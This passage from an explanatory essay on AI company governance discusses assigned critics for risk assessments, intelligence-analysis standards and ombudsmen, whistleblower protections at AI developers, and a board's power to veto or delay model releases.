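One plausible explanation is that people don't feel they have to answer an objection when they know the critic is only playing a part. The experiments used short discussions among people with little at stake, so the effect could be smaller among experts who know the critic has found a real flaw. An assigned critic may still be better than none. In a 1990 review of earlier experiments, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy generally improved decisions compared with relying on an expert's recommendation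 alone.

Developers could get more useful criticism by choosing reviewers who already disagree. Anthropic could have asked one of the five employees who gave worrying answers in the Opus 4.6 survey to spend a week writing the strongest case that the model had crossed the threshold, then given it to the executives unedited. This would take a skilled researcher away from other work, and the researcher might worry about being seen as a pessimist. It would also achieve little if the executives read the critique only after announcing the launch.

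### Standards for analysts

After the failures over Iraq, Congress passed a law in 2004 requiring American intelligence agencies to protect the objectivity of their analysis. Under standards first issued in 2007, analysts must explain how good their sources are, say how confident they are and why, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider other explanations. An ombudsman hears complaints about bias and political pressure.

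Developers could apply the same standards to risk assessments. A reviewer could then point to specific omissions, which is easier than accusing a colleague of bias. The main drawbacks are the extra time and longer, more cautious documents. Scoring reports against the standards is also difficult. Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues found in 2019 that individual raters often disagreed, and that combined scores from several raters were much more reliable. An analyst can also learn to add a routine paragraph on "alternative explanations" without seriously considering any of them.

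The ombudsman's record shows both the value and the limits of the job. In January 2021, Barry Zulauf, then the ombudsman, reported to the Senate on intelligence about foreign interference in the 2020 election. He found that officials had politicised work on Russia, and that some analysts had been reluctant to let the administration use their work on China because they disliked its policies. Few inquiries find bias in both directions, which makes his more credible, but he reported two months after the election.

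Standards also don't protect the people who apply them. In May 2025, the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, removed the two leaders of the National Intelligence Council. The council had recently contradicted the administration's claim that Venezuela's government directed a criminal gang. Her office said that the two had politicised intelligence. Whoever was right, other intelligence analysts could easily have concluded that reporting an unwelcome finding was dangerous.

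### Protection for people who speak up

An employee who can safely report a problem gives the board or a regulator information that executives might hold back. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* list three ways to raise a concern: an emergency system, an open forum, and an anonymous channel for violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the policy, staff can also report to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the board hears about reports every quarter. Anthropic promises to protect people who report problems from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

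In the comparison of frameworks, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 90% on encouraging staff to speak up. OpenAI scored 25% because it mentioned a whistleblowing policy in its framework but did not promise to protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

Retaliation is a serious problem elsewhere. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed about 17% of the cases, more than the financial regulator or the auditors did. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. These employees' complaints became public, so others who settled a problem quietly may have fared better.

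Reporting channels work best for clear violations, such as a skipped test or a false statement. An employee who thinks colleagues keep settling close calls in the company's favour may have no violation to report. The more discretion a safety framework gives executives, the fewer decisions can violate it. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in October also shows that staff need to know in advance what they can tell an outside evaluator. A company could easily list what they can share while still protecting secrets such as how it trains its models.

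### A veto for the board

OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decision to release a model, but the release doesn't need its approval. To stop a release, the board has to find out about it, form a view and act in time, whereas a board that must approve a release can block it by doing nothing. Under the framework of the South Korean company Naver, the board or its risk committee makes the final decision, according to the same comparison.

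Directors can't use their power to reverse a decision they don't know about. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when the company launched ChatGPT in November 2022, later said that the directors learned of the launch on Twitter. A year later, the board dismissed the CEO, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. This showed that directors can have full legal authority and still be unable to enforce a decision, although the dispute was not about stopping a particular model.

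Directors might do better with a narrower power, such as the power to delay one release for 30 days. A delay would threaten the company much less than dismissing its chief executive, so staff and investors would have less reason to revolt. The board would also need its own advisers and the risk assessment results in time to read them. If directors received 200 pages the evening before a launch, they would probably approve the launch, and the company could truthfully say that the board had reviewed the risk.

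A veto can also do harm when the board is too cautious. In the earlier example of a developer with 1,000 models, executives who override three in four warnings lose 1,665 units of value compared with executives who follow them all. A board that enforced every warning would recover that loss. But it would lose 10 units each time it blocked a safe model that had passed the test, so blocking about 167 of the 882 such models would cancel the gain. The board could therefore make quite a few mistakes and still be worth having, as long as releasing a dangerous model does as much harm as the example assumes.
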